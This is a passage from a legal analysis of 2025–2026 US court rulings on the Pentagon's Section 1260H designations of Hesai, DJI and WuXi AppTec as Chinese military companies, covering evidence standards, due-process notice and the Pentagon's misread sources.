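There was also evidence that Hesai had worked on two state-backed lidar projects between 2017 and 2021, one for China's economic planning agency and the other with its science ministry. Both agencies promote military-civil fusion. Hesai said the projects themselves were not military, and Friedman accepted that this might be true. He still gave the projects some weight as signs that Hesai had cooperated with agencies whose agenda was partly military.

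Hesai reported in its own submission that lidar made by Ouster, an American competitor, had apparently been found on modified Russian or Chinese military vehicles. Friedman took this as support for the Pentagon's view that lidar has substantial military uses. It is good evidence for that view, but it doesn't show that Hesai has any tie to an army, since the sensors came from another company.

This record passed partly because a technology's military uses were directly at issue under Friedman's test, whereas Contreras had rejected the technology evidence against Xiaomi as irrelevant to affiliation. It also passed because the substantial evidence standard is low, and Friedman gave the Pentagon further deference on national security and on technical questions about military equipment. Even so, he first described the evidence only as "likely sufficient".

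### What the test means for other companies

Hesai's chief executive had sworn that nobody had designed, evaluated or validated its lidar for military specifications. The Pentagon called this irrelevant, and Judge Friedman agreed that it contradicted nothing in the Pentagon's decision. Under his test, then, a company has to show that its type of technology has little military use, and proving that it has no military customers is not enough. Makers of drones, advanced chips or AI models would find this very hard to show, and a judge will usually defer to the Pentagon on the question.

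The only other limit on listing is that a company must fit one of the law's categories, and its address can be enough for that. Hesai had objected that the Pentagon listed it but not Volvo. Friedman replied that a company in a fusion zone stays off the list if it does not contribute to the defense industrial base. That answer is less reassuring for Qualcomm or Amazon Web Services, because the military uses of chips and cloud computing are hard to call insubstantial. Friedman acknowledged that the statute did not prevent the Pentagon from listing subsidiaries of American companies.

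The finding is of little help in deciding whether to sell chips to Hesai. It establishes that the company makes a useful kind of sensor and has facilities in places where local officials promote fusion, but not that it would pass the chips to the PLA. The government's lawyer told Friedman that the law was meant mainly to keep threats out of the US government's supply chain, and less to keep China from getting ahead militarily. The risk that Hesai's lidar could send data to Beijing is a reason not to buy from the company, but whether to sell to it is a separate question.

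### Why the label triggers a right to be heard

Hesai appealed. *Judges Scrutinize DOD's Claim Of Hesai's China Military Ties* (Foretek, 2026) reports that at the March 2026 argument, the judges pressed the government's lawyer on the Pentagon's broad reading of the law and its basis for linking Hesai to the Chinese military. On August 18, the D.C. Circuit unanimously reversed Friedman's judgment, in an opinion by Garcia, because the Pentagon had not given Hesai a chance to respond before relisting it. The court did not decide whether the evidence was good enough or what the statute covers, and it neither approved nor rejected Friedman's "substantial military application" test.

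The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking away a person's liberty or property without due process of law, and corporations count as persons for this purpose. Damage to a reputation triggers this protection only if the government also took away a legal right or shut the person out of their trade, a rule courts call the "stigma-plus" doctrine.

The doctrine grew out of a 1971 Supreme Court case. A Wisconsin police chief had posted signs in a town's liquor stores forbidding them to sell alcohol to a named woman. The signs both shamed her and took away a right her neighbors still had. The Court held that she should have received notice and a hearing first. The D.C. Circuit later applied the same reasoning to companies that officials automatically exclude from a category of government contracts, because such a company loses the right to compete for those contracts like anyone else.

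Hesai's case fit this pattern. The government did not dispute that the label "Chinese military company" hurt Hesai's reputation. The additional legal loss came from the bans on federal contracts and funding that Congress attached to the list after creating it. A company probably could not have made this argument in 2021, before those bans existed. A company's claim to be heard before being labeled grows stronger as Congress attaches more consequences to the label.

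The government argued that Hesai had not named any contract or grant it wanted. Garcia answered that being ineligible was the injury, whether or not Hesai wanted a particular contract. In the liquor case, the Supreme Court had not asked whether the woman planned to buy a drink. Garcia left open whether the result would differ for a company that disclaimed any interest in federal business, or whose work was too remote from it for the exclusion to matter. The choice of argument also matters, since DJI's due-process claim had failed four days earlier after the company argued only that the label shut it out of its trade.

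### What the Pentagon owes a company

To decide what process Hesai should have received, the court turned to its cases on foreign terrorist organizations. In a 2001 case, the Secretary of State had designated two Iranian opposition groups together as one such organization. The D.C. Circuit held that once the Secretary had tentatively decided to do so, the groups were entitled to

1. notice of the coming designation;
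2. the unclassified material the Secretary planned to rely on;
3. a chance to rebut it, at least in writing, before the decision became final.

In 2010 the court applied these requirements to an organization that wanted to get off the terrorist list. The State Department had let it submit evidence, but the organization could not see the unclassified evidence against it until the decision was final. The court held that this was not a meaningful chance to respond. Hesai was in much the same position in October 2024, because the Pentagon had Hesai's letters, but Hesai had written them without seeing the new grounds.

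Garcia saw no reason to require less for Section 1260H than for terrorist designations. The required procedure is modest enough to apply to both, even though a terrorist designation is arguably far more severe and so calls for more protection. The Pentagon need not hold an oral hearing or hand over classified evidence, and it can still reject everything the company writes. The main constraint is that the company must be able to respond before publication, so letting it ask for reconsideration afterward is not enough.

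### Evasion and harmless error

The government first argued that advance notice would endanger national security, because a warned company might spin off assets, conceal its owners or otherwise hide its links to a foreign government before the Pentagon could act. Garcia accepted that this danger could sometimes justify acting without notice, but said the government must give specific reasons why notice would create it in the case at hand. He contrasted Hesai's case with one from 1974 in which officials had seized a yacht without warning; its owner could have sailed it out of reach. Hesai was publicly traded, and because it was already on the list, it had known for months that the Pentagon was interested in it.

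That reply is strongest for companies the Pentagon has listed before. A private company with hidden owners and no earlier listing would give the government a better argument for secrecy. Advance notice would also do more harm on an export-control list, because a company could use the warning to stockpile chips, which it can't do with Pentagon contracts.

Friedman had accepted the second defense. He had not decided whether Hesai was entitled to notice, because he thought any violation was harmless. Hesai had not identified any evidence or arguments it would have added, and the Pentagon already had Hesai's letters. The dispute was also mostly about what the statute meant and how strong the evidence was, and Hesai could argue both in court.

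Garcia reversed the presumption. In the terrorism cases, the D.C. Circuit had no particular reason to think the groups could have changed the Secretary's mind, but it refused to assume they could not. When an agency skips a required procedure altogether, any uncertainty about the effect counts against the agency. The effect was very uncertain here, because the October decision included grounds and evidence that Hesai had never had a chance to answer.

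The Defense One article shows why it matters that a company be heard before it is designated. In court, Hesai could argue that the article was weak evidence, but the judge only had to decide whether a reasonable official could rely on it. Before the designation, Hesai could have tried to persuade the official not to rely on it. Hesai could also have answered the suggested connection to China Electronics Technology Group with its own documents, which it ordinarily could not add in court.

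### Why Hesai is still listed

Courts often cancel agency decisions they find unlawful. Garcia instead sent the decision back to the Pentagon and left the designation in force while officials gave Hesai the missing procedure, a remedy called remand without vacatur. The D.C. Circuit had done the same in the terrorism cases because of the foreign policy and security concerns behind those designations.

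The Pentagon listed Hesai again in June 2026, while the appeal was pending. Garcia thought the second listing arguably weakened the security case for keeping the 2024 designation, but also meant that cancelling that designation would change little. He set no deadline for the Pentagon's new decision. The remedy leaves Hesai with a label the court found the Pentagon had applied unlawfully, and gives the Pentagon little reason to hurry. Tysse told Todd that the label had already jeopardized planned US manufacturing, hurt Hesai's share price and scared customers.

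The June listing may have the same defect. In explaining why the new list did not make Hesai's appeal pointless, Garcia said the failure to give notice "may already have recurred". The list's published justifications do not fix this, because a company that first sees the reasons when it is designated has no chance to reply beforehand. Other companies on the June list that received no warning could therefore raise the same objection.

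After the ruling, Morgan Lewis said in *Section 1260H Listings, Affiliate Past Performance, and Best-Value Awards* that the Pentagon might have to revise its procedures. By early December 2026, the Pentagon had apparently not announced a new notice procedure or a new decision on Hesai, and there was no public sign that it had asked the court to rehear the case. Congress could set out a procedure in the annual defense bill. The U.S. House's defense bill for fiscal 2027, *H. R. 8800* (2026), came out of committee on June 15, two months before the ruling, so the committee's version could not have addressed the ruling.

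The Pentagon removed WuXi AppTec from the list on November 10 to comply with a separate court order. According to Bureaucracy Times' *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (2026), the Pentagon reserved the right in its notice to relist the company on additional grounds. In October 2024 it relisted Hesai within hours of removing it. To relist WuXi, the Pentagon will first have to show the company its unclassified evidence and wait for a reply, unless it can give a specific reason for secrecy.

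## DJI: inference from subsidies and reasons kept secret

The Pentagon listed DJI, the world's largest drone maker, more than a year before it listed Hesai. DJI is a private company in Shenzhen whose American customers include police and fire departments, businesses and hobbyists. It says it makes no military drones and forbids combat use of its products.

The Pentagon first listed DJI in October 2022, without warning. DJI petitioned for removal in July 2023 and later filed freedom-of-information requests for the reasons. It had received no response to those requests by 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025), an opinion by Judge Friedman, who also decided Hesai's case. The Pentagon refused the petition and listed DJI again in January 2024. Officials did not send DJI the internal report behind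 that listing until September, when they provided a "courtesy copy" after DJI threatened to sue. DJI replied that the report contained numerous factual errors, the Pentagon declined to remove the company from the list, and DJI sued in October.

In January 2025 the Pentagon listed DJI a third time, relying on a new report from December 2024, and DJI changed its lawsuit to challenge that listing. Friedman ruled for the Pentagon in September 2025. On August 14, 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld most of that ruling and reversed one part, in an opinion by Garcia. By then the Pentagon had listed DJI a fourth time, in a new list published in June.

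The December 2024 report gave one ground based on state ownership and three based on military-civil fusion. The ownership ground would have been enough by itself, but each fusion ground also required a finding that DJI contributed to China's defense industrial base.

| Finding in the December 2024 report | Main public evidence | Friedman, 2025 | D.C. Circuit, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state owns DJI | Investments by three state-owned companies | Rejected | Not addressed |
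| DJI knowingly receives state assistance | A "National Enterprise Technology Center" title | Upheld | Upheld |
| DJI is affiliated with MIIT | An employee's research project and a drone safety standard | Rejected | Not addressed |
| DJI has ties to a fusion zone | A 2019 plan to build in Xi'an | Rejected | Not addressed |
| DJI contributes to the defense industrial base | None, because the Pentagon redacted its reasoning | Upheld | Sent back to Friedman |

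### Shares without control

The Pentagon claimed that SASAC, the central government's shareholding agency, owned DJI through three state-owned investors, but it did not know how much any of them had invested.

By October 2024, the Pentagon's own sources listed only one of the three, China Chengtong Holdings, as a current investor. Press articles reported that Chengtong had bought into DJI in 2018, and a commercial database still listed it as a shareholder in 2024. DJI had told the Pentagon in letters in July 2023 and September 2024 that Chengtong no longer held a stake. Friedman allowed the Pentagon to rely on the database instead of DJI's letters because the letters were unsworn, although it was unclear whether the database report was newer than the second letter.

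A DJI executive later swore that Chengtong had stopped being an investor by June 2023. Of the other two companies, the executive said, Guangdong Hengjian had never invested and SDIC had held only a passive interest in a fund run by an American company. The declaration came too late to enter the administrative record, so a court could accept the finding that Chengtong held some shares even though it was quite possibly false.

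Friedman still rejected the Pentagon's ownership argument because he held that "owned" in Section 1260H requires some level of control. The Pentagon had relied on the dictionary definition of "own" as to have or hold as property. On that reading, a supermarket chain would become state-owned if a state fund bought 1 percent of it. Friedman thought the words around "owned" pointed to control, and Contreras had read the similar wording of Section 1237 the same way in the Xiaomi and Luokung cases.

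Friedman didn't say how much control is enough. DJI had proposed the 50 percent ownership threshold that the Treasury uses for its sanctions list, but he didn't need to choose a threshold because the Pentagon could not give a figure for the stake in DJI. He didn't insist on a figure, and circumstantial evidence, such as signs that Chengtong took part in DJI's operational decisions, might have been enough. The Pentagon answered that private Chinese companies are hard to investigate and that courts should defer to it on national security. Friedman accepted both points but not as a substitute for the missing evidence.

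The control requirement may matter less for later listings. In June 2026 the Pentagon wrote that DJI was "indirectly affiliated" with SASAC, instead of claiming as before that SASAC owned it. The December 2024 amendments had added that relationship to the law. A shareholding far too small for control might still count as affiliation if a court thinks it makes the association "close".

### Ties to a ministry and a fusion zone

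Friedman's treatment of the MIIT evidence gives some idea of what "close" requires, even though he applied the older law. DJI had proposed the new definition, "close formal or informal association", and the Pentagon's definition was not materially different.

The Pentagon cited the work of Zhang Yuxin, a DJI safety manager who was also an associate professor at Jilin University. Zhang had led part of an MIIT research project on computing systems for vehicles and left the project in October 2022. Friedman found that this showed, at most, a past tie between the ministry and one employee. The Pentagon also noted that MIIT had named DJI a main drafter of a national safety standard for civilian drones. Friedman gave this more weight, but he did not think one past collaboration made DJI an affiliate of the ministry. He rejected DJI's argument that an affiliation must be military, so a longer civilian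 partnership could have satisfied the test.

The Pentagon made plain mistakes in its fusion-zone finding. It treated two development zones in Xi'an as the same place. It also implied that DJI's new headquarters was in one of them, when the building is in Shenzhen, more than 1,000 miles away. The only remaining support for the finding was a 2019 announcement that DJI intended to build a research center in the Xi'an High-Tech Industrial Development Zone, and there was no evidence that it had done so.

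DJI does have an office there. It said so in its original complaint, filed before the Pentagon made its new decision, but the Pentagon neither cited the office in its report nor put evidence of it in the record, so Friedman could not count it. DJI may well have met the statutory test on this ground even though the Pentagon failed to prove it. Still, a rented office is very weak evidence of military work.

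### From a title to a subsidy

The only fusion ground to survive was that DJI was "knowingly receiving assistance" from the Chinese government through science and technology efforts that the country's military industrial planning apparatus had initiated. The Pentagon reached this conclusion in four steps:

1. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, is part of the military planning apparatus.
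2. In December 2020 the NDRC recognized DJI as one of 1,636 National Enterprise Technology Centers.
3. According to a news article, these centers enjoy subsidies and tax breaks.
4. DJI therefore receives such assistance, and knows it.

The evidence of the NDRC's military ties was good. The agency does economic planning for China's National Defense Mobilization Commission and works with military officials on fusion policy, and DJI did not seriously dispute this. But the NDRC also plans the civilian economy, so a benefit from it may have nothing to do with weapons. DJI pointed out that the technology-center program includes makers of cars, dishwashers and sausages.

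Friedman answered that the assistance did not have to be military, as long as the planning apparatus had initiated the program that provided it. DJI compared its title to the prize that Xiaomi's founder had shared with a chili sauce maker, which Contreras had found inadequate. Friedman replied that Contreras was applying a different law, under which the prize had to show something like effective control. He added that a sausage maker with the title would stay off the list because it would not contribute to the defense industrial base. On this reading, the distinction between military and civilian companies depends almost entirely on the contribution finding rather than the title.

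Nobody disputed that DJI held the title, but the parties disagreed over whether it had received anything as a result. The article, from the website Shenzhen Entrepreneurship and Innovation Financial Service Platform, described tax breaks, special funding from ministries and state-owned capital funds, and cash subsidies from provinces and cities of up to 5 million to 15 million yuan (about $700,000 to $2 million). DJI objected that this showed only what such centers were eligible for. The statute uses the present tense, "receiving", and the article did not identify a payment that DJI had received through the program.

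Friedman was not persuaded by the Pentagon's reply that assistance in the recent past was enough, so the Pentagon had to rely on an inference that DJI was still receiving it. Garcia found that inference reasonable for several reasons. According to the article, centers "enjoy" benefits, which naturally suggests that they receive them. One benefit was a lower tax rate on imported equipment, which most companies would take if they could. DJI had also sought and won many other state subsidies, and nothing in the record suggested that the title or its benefits had expired.

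The best evidence in the chain is the same article's report that DJI successfully applied for hundreds of policy subsidies in 2020. If a town's pensioners enjoy free bus travel, a particular pensioner may still never take the bus, but she probably travels free if she is known to claim every other discount in town. DJI's record of claiming subsidies similarly makes the conclusion probable, which is more than the substantial evidence standard requires.

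DJI asserted in its appeal brief that it had never received assistance through the title. Garcia dismissed this as a "self-serving assertion by counsel". Tax records or a sworn statement would have been better evidence, but DJI would have had to submit them before the Pentagon decided. Officials had told the company that they were reviewing its status, but had given it no advance notice of the listing.

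The Pentagon also inferred control from Chengtong's investment, but the court rejected that inference. The Pentagon had no direct evidence in either case. It inferred the subsidies from how the program worked and how DJI usually behaved. For control, it knew only that Chengtong held a stake of unknown size, and it had no evidence of how Chengtong used that stake. Courts give agencies considerable room to draw conclusions from facts, but those facts must make the conclusion likely.

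Even if the inference is correct, it establishes very little about whether DJI has ties to the military. The law sets no minimum amount of assistance, so a tax break on imported equipment would satisfy it. A supplier deciding whether DJI might pass advanced chips to the PLA would learn only that DJI does research the Chinese government wants to encourage.

### The missing explanation

In the version of the December 2024 report that DJI received, the Pentagon had blacked out all the text under the heading "DJI Contributes to the Chinese Defense Industrial Base". It had also blacked out part of its reasoning for the finding on state assistance, including a second, classified basis.

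The Pentagon gave the court the full report privately. In March 2025 DJI asked to see the classified material. Export Compliance Daily's *DJI Says Pentagon Should Be Ordered to Produce Confidential Info* (2025) reports that the company argued its counsel already had a Top Secret clearance, so the judge did not need to review the evidence alone. At a hearing that July, Judge Friedman said he might have to read the classified reasoning himself, according to Law360's case timeline, *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense*.

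He ruled without it. He agreed with the government's lawyers that drones and cameras by their nature have substantial military uses, which was enough under the test he had set out in Hesai's case. The public record contained evidence that the Russian and Ukrainian militaries had modified DJI drones to carry small explosives. He thought DJI's ban on combat use made no difference because it did not change what the drones could do.

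That evidence convincingly shows that DJI's drones are useful in war. It is much less closely connected to China's defense industry, because the armies involved were Russia's and Ukraine's, and DJI had suspended sales to business partners in both countries. Friedman's test did not require a closer connection.

Garcia reversed under the *Chenery* rule, which limits a court to the agency's own reasons, without deciding whether the evidence was strong enough. Friedman had supplied reasons without knowing whether the Pentagon shared them. The blacked-out pages might have had nothing to do with Russia, Ukraine or the general usefulness of drones. The government's lawyers made the same mistake when they argued that other parts of the public record supported the finding.

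At oral argument, Garcia repeatedly asked DJI's lawyer, Derek Shaffer, what "contributing" to the defense industrial base meant. Shaffer told Todd that he deliberately offered no definition because the Pentagon had to supply one first. The tactic worked, but it is also part of why the appeals court did not define the statute's central term.

*Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation* (McNabb, 2026) quotes a DJI spokesperson who welcomed "the Court's finding that the public record contained insufficient evidence". The spokesperson's statement overstates the ruling. Garcia found that the Pentagon had given no public explanation, and he left open whether its secret explanation was adequate.

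Secrecy may be necessary to protect an informant or an intercepted message, but it also prevents DJI from catching errors as it did in the parts of the report it could read. One of those parts placed its headquarters in Xi'an, and DJI could point out that this was wrong. A lawyer with a security clearance would partly solve this problem. The lawyer could challenge a bad argument in the classified pages but normally could not ask anyone at DJI whether a classified claim was true.

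### Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell

DJI also argued that the Pentagon had singled it out. It said that Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell were also National Enterprise Technology Centers and made products with military uses, but that the Pentagon had not listed them and had not explained why.

Friedman read the statute as letting the Secretary choose which qualifying companies to list. DJI disagreed because the law orders the Secretary to identify "each entity" that he determines to be a Chinese military company. Garcia rejected DJI's claim of unequal treatment on narrower grounds. DJI had put no evidence in the record that the other companies were comparable. Even if they were, an agency has to explain unequal treatment only when it has actually decided the other cases. The Securities and Exchange Commission had done so in one case DJI cited, approving two bitcoin products and refusing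 a similar third, but there was no sign that the Pentagon had ever considered listing Volkswagen. Garcia thought DJI's rule would force officials to investigate every similar company in the world before they could list one.

This is a sensible answer to a company that wants to escape the list by pointing at others, but it does not resolve the doubt about the criterion. The list had 188 companies in June 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist* (2026). Even if all of them were among the 1,636 technology centers, the Pentagon would have listed only about one center in nine. Some of the rest presumably have no American operations or make nothing of military value. Others may qualify but have never been examined, and a listed competitor has no practical way to make the Pentagon examine them.

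### Why DJI lost the argument that Hesai won

The Pentagon listed both DJI and Hesai without giving them a chance to respond, but only Hesai won on that ground, mainly because their lawyers made different arguments. On appeal, DJI claimed only that the label's stigma broadly shut it out of its business. It had lost one of its largest US contractors and another major client, and several states had barred their agencies from using its drones.

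Garcia compared DJI with a dairy company from an earlier case. The dairy got nearly all of its business from government contracts, and an official finding that it lacked integrity had effectively closed it. DJI's claim failed because the company still led its market after several years on the list. Garcia cited an estimate that it held 90 percent of the world's consumer drone market.

Hesai had argued that the listing legally excluded it from federal contracts, an argument that required no proof of lost sales. The same exclusion applied to DJI. Its appeal brief mentioned the ban on Pentagon contracts, but Garcia held that DJI had forfeited the argument by not developing it. DJI had raised the argument before Friedman and then seemed to drop it. Friedman thought it would fail anyway, partly because DJI had not said it intended to bid for any contract. Four days after the DJI ruling, Garcia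 rejected that reasoning in Hesai's case, so DJI probably gave up a winning argument.

*Court upholds Department of Defense designation of DJI*, a client alert from the law firm White & Case, reports that Friedman also ruled against DJI because he found it had received enough process. DJI had learned the Pentagon's reasons and could respond in a delisting petition. The Hesai decision undercuts this reasoning too, since it requires the government to hear a company before the listing takes effect. If the Pentagon gave DJI no chance to respond before the June 2026 listing, the company could presumably bring the stronger version of its claim against that listing.

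### The classified record returns to Friedman

Garcia declined to read the classified report and sent it back to Friedman, who may now decide whether it supports the contribution finding. Friedman may also consider whether DJI or its lawyers can see any of it. DJI stays on the list in the meantime, according to Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban*. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a ruling on either question. If Friedman upholds the finding on the secret evidence alone, the public may never learn why the Pentagon thinks DJI contributes to China's defense industry.

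In its June 2026 listing, the Pentagon again cited MIIT and a fusion zone, two grounds that Friedman had rejected on the earlier record, and added an affiliation with the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary police force. It also cited a "Single Champion" title, which the amended law names as a form of state assistance. Garcia did not decide whether the new grounds had factual support or could justify the listing by themselves. He let the lawsuit continue because he thought the older listing might still be harming DJI's reputation, but he left the parties free to show later that the new list had made the suit pointless.

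Even a complete victory would not restore DJI's position in the American market. McNabb reports that in December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission added foreign-made drones, with some exceptions, to its Covered List of equipment it considers a security risk. That restriction applies to DJI because its drones are made abroad, so the commission did not need to find that the company had any link to the Chinese military.

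## WuXi AppTec: a designation built on misread sources

WuXi AppTec is a Shanghai company that tests and manufactures drugs for other firms. Its lawsuit matters for AI because it gave the fullest public view so far of how the Pentagon puts a designation together. The government did not rely on classified evidence, so a judge could compare the Pentagon's internal report with its sources and publish what he found. The same Pentagon office listed Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and the facial-recognition company Yitu in the same notice, with equally brief justifications.

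WuXi had a lot to lose. About 70 percent of its 2025 revenue came from American customers, and it was finishing a $600 million factory in Delaware. Its founder and controlling shareholder, Ge Li, is a US citizen.

### Two years of briefings

WuXi first briefed the Pentagon in August 2024, partly to dispute news reports that linked it to PLA scientists. Officials asked follow-up questions, WuXi answered in writing, and the list published in January 2025 did not include the company. WuXi AppTec's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) treats this as a decision in the company's favor, which the Pentagon later reversed without explanation. The omission is weak evidence of such a decision, because the Pentagon doesn't publish the names of companies it has examined and cleared. WuXi also asked for a second briefing because Congress had broadened the definition since the first.

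At the time of the second briefing, on November 24, 2025, WuXi did not know that Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg had written to the congressional armed services committees on October 7, naming it among several companies that should be added to the list. The press reported the letter within two days of the briefing. When WuXi asked about it, the Pentagon declined to comment and said it would follow up with any questions. According to the complaint, it never did. In December, nine members of Congress also urged the Pentagon to list WuXi.

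A new list appeared on the Federal Register's website on February 13, 2026. Its one sentence about WuXi described the company as indirectly owned by SASAC, the central government's shareholding agency, and indirectly affiliated with the PLA and with SASTIND, which coordinates defense research. The Federal Register took the list down about an hour later at the Pentagon's request. The Washington Examiner's *Government withdraws published annual list of companies with Chinese military ties* (2026) found no explanation beyond a note that an agency had requested the withdrawal. WuXi's complaint cites press reports that the White House and the Pentagon disagreed about listing Chinese companies before Trump met Xi Jinping. If so, diplomacy affected when the list came out but has no bearing on whether WuXi belonged on it.

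WuXi wrote to Feinberg on June 8 to dispute each part of the February sentence. A few hours later the Pentagon posted the new list with the sentence unchanged. The Federal Register notice is dated June 5, so the Pentagon had apparently settled the wording before the letter arrived. WuXi sued on June 11.

### Three conclusions from three documents

The internal report behind the sentence is dated May 29, 2026, and WuXi first saw it when the government produced parts of the administrative record in court. Before that date, Feinberg had told Congress in October that WuXi should be listed, and the Pentagon had published the report's three conclusions in February. Officials may have had an earlier draft, but WuXi suspected otherwise. BioCentury's *WuXi AppTec says 1260H listing based on ‘demonstrably false’ assertions* (2026) quotes the company's charge that the government "started with a desired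 conclusion" and then searched the internet for evidence.

In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), Chief Judge James Boasberg reviews the 23-page report, which gives three grounds for the listing. The evidence he describes for them comes from only three documents: two web posts about an investment fund and a table of official approvals for drug studies.

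| Ground | Claim in the report | Content of the source |
|---|---|---|
| SASAC indirectly owns WuXi | A state-owned aircraft maker's fund holds 5.32% of WuXi | WuXi shares made up 5.32% of the fund |
| WuXi is indirectly affiliated with SASTIND | WuXi won approval for five sets of studies and ran them with SASTIND-supervised universities | Others won the approvals; WuXi's units were outside laboratories |
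| WuXi is indirectly affiliated with the PLA | A WuXi subsidiary won approval for a study with a PLA hospital | Novo Nordisk won the approval; the subsidiary was one of three outside laboratories |

### The 5.32 percent stake

The aircraft maker is the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), which is owned by SASAC and is itself on the 1260H list. Its fund is called the AVIC Military-Civilian Integration Selected Fund. A 2019 web post listed WuXi among the fund's top holdings, at 5.32 percent. The report took this to mean that the fund owned 5.32 percent of WuXi, but the figure was the share of the fund's money invested in WuXi stock.

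The difference between the two is enormous when the fund is small and the company is large. The fund's share of WuXi was

5.32% × (value of the fund ÷ value of WuXi)

so the report's figure could be right only if the fund were worth as much as the whole of WuXi. By the company's calculation, a 5.32 percent stake would have cost about $850 million in 2019, which puts WuXi's value at about $16 billion. The same $850 million was more than 40 times everything the fund owned at the end of that year. WuXi says the fund had actually bought about $200,000 of its shares on the open market. Dividing $200,000 by $16 billion gives roughly 0.001 percent of the company's equity, so the report overstated the stake more than 4,000 times.

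The 5.32 percent figure comes from the second quarter of 2019 and the fund's total assets from December, but the mismatch hardly matters. Even 5.32 percent of the December assets would have been at most about $1.1 million, or 0.007 percent of WuXi. The law firm Ropes & Gray presents the $200,000 figure as the court's conclusion, but Boasberg declined to adopt it because it came from outside the administrative record, and he could see without it that the report had confused two percentages.

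The report also cited a 2024 post as evidence of an "undisclosed investment" by AVIC. That post described the same 2019 holding, so the report counted one small share purchase twice. The post also stated that the 5.32 percent was a share of the fund's net asset value, which should have alerted its readers to the mistake. The government's lawyers repeated the error in July, when they told the court that a SASAC-owned entity "itself owns more than 5 percent of WuXi's equity".

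The designation had another weakness, which Boasberg did not need to discuss. The statute requires the Secretary to use the most recent information available, but the evidence of this holding was seven years old, and a fund can sell publicly traded shares within a day.

### Laboratory work described as partnership

The other two grounds came from a list of approvals that China's science ministry issued in October 2022. Drug companies need the ministry's permission to use human genetic material in clinical studies. For each study, the list names the applicant, the hospital, a contract research organization and any third-party laboratories. WuXi and its subsidiaries appear only as third-party laboratories.

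According to the report, WuXi had "received approval" for the studies and conducted them "in partnership with" Peking, Xiamen, Shanghai Jiao Tong, Jilin and Sichuan universities, all of which SASTIND supervises. But the applicants were mostly global pharmaceutical companies, some American or European. The universities were involved because the studies took place at their affiliated hospitals. The list mentioned no agreement or other dealings between WuXi and a university.

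Steve Yang, WuXi's co-chief executive, said in a declaration that in such studies the drug company chooses a hospital and a laboratory, signs a separate contract with each, and itself applies to the ministry. He said WuXi processes the samples at its own facilities and does not deal with the hospital or the university. Boasberg used this account to show how much the report had assumed, but he did not adopt it as fact because it too was outside the record.

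If Yang is right, the laboratory's connection to SASTIND has four links: the drug company hired the laboratory, the company also hired the hospital, the hospital is affiliated with the university, and SASTIND supervises the university. The report did not explain why this amounted to the "close" association the law requires.

Another entry on the same list shows where the reasoning leads. The University of Michigan was the applicant for a study at a hospital affiliated with Peking University, one of the five universities the report had used against WuXi. Michigan therefore had a more direct part in that study than a laboratory would. If WuXi's role were enough, Boasberg wrote, the same reasoning would turn "a member of the Big Ten" into a Chinese military company. (The Big Ten is an American college sports conference.)

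The PLA ground sounds the most serious but had the least evidence behind it. It relied on a single entry for a study at the Chinese People's Liberation Army General Hospital. The study tested an obesity drug, according to BioCentury's *DoD presents case for designating WuXi AppTec a Chinese military company* (2026). The Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk was the applicant, and WuXi's Shanghai subsidiary was one of three laboratories. The report added that nothing showed the study had ended, but an unfinished study would not mean that WuXi's subsidiary was running it.

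Boasberg also doubted whether Section 1260H covers "indirect affiliation", because grammatically the words "directly or indirectly" seemed to him to apply most naturally to ownership and control, not affiliation. He left the question open. The answer could matter a great deal to Tencent, which develops AI models, because the June notice gives indirect affiliation with the PLA as the only reason for listing it. The Pentagon might avoid the problem by dropping the word "indirectly", since the definition already covers informal associations, but it would still have to show that the association was close.

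### The government's defense

The government argued that an agency's finding can stand even if the evidence also supports a different reading, and that officials need not draw the inferences a company prefers. Both rules are sound, and similar deference helped the Pentagon keep its finding that DJI received state assistance. But officials in the DJI case had described a program correctly and inferred that DJI used it, whereas for WuXi they misdescribed the facts they were reasoning from. Boasberg called the 5.32 percent claim "a misstatement of the evidence", so deference could not make it a reasonable inference.

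The government also said that WuXi had not pointed to a direct contradiction in the evidence, an argument that had worked against Hesai. But in WuXi's case, the report contradicted the documents it cited.

The Pentagon may have had a better case. Boasberg accepted that laboratory work on these studies might have some bearing on affiliation, depending on the actual relationship. The Pentagon could have described WuXi's role accurately, found out how often it did such work and what contact it had with the hospitals, and explained why it considered the association close. With a definition this broad and review this deferential, a judge might have upheld that, even though it would have been a weak reason to call a company military. Members of Congress had made other allegations about WuXi, but the court could not use them to uphold the listing because they were not among the report's three grounds.

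The case also can't show how often such errors occur, because companies are more likely to sue when the evidence against them is poor. The reports on Alibaba or Yitu may be much better. But the Pentagon's process missed a mistake that a reader could find by opening the cited web page, and the mistake ended up in a court brief. Outsiders could not have found it from the published one-sentence justification, and the justifications for the AI companies in the same notice are no easier to check.

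### Customers left before any ban applied

To get an injunction, WuXi also had to show that it was suffering harm that a later victory could not repair, which was the less certain part of its case. BioCentury's *WuXi AppTec’s injunction may hinge on ‘irreparable harm’* (2026) reports that Boasberg was skeptical of key parts of the government's case at the July hearing but gave no hint of his view on harm.

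WuXi offered evidence that business partners had already reacted to the label. Within weeks, one American drug company paused all dealings with it, another put every joint project on hold, and two ended or redirected programs, citing their need to obtain or keep government funding. A longstanding customer adopted a company-wide policy and ended its business with WuXi. An online marketplace for research services blocked purchases from WuXi unless a customer obtained a special exception. A supplier suspended shipments, citing the designation in writing.

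No law required customers to take work away from WuXi. The Pentagon contract ban covers the Pentagon's own dealings with listed companies, and few of WuXi's customers are government agencies. The customers were mostly worried about the BIOSECURE Act of December 2025, which will shut a "biotechnology company of concern" out of federal work and keep its customers from using its services in such work. The government's budget office had not yet named any such companies, and Greenberg Traurig's *BIOSECURE Act Update* estimates that the bans will not begin until about August or September 2028, two years after WuXi began losing work.

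The government called these fears speculative. Boasberg answered that WuXi was being injured by what its customers were already doing, regardless of what the budget office decided later. The customers also had good reasons to move early, since a drug takes years to develop and switching manufacturers can mean validating production again, transferring test methods and filing more papers with the Food and Drug Administration. A customer that expects to be forced out in 2028 should start looking for a replacement well before then, and once it has paid for the move, it is unlikely to come back.

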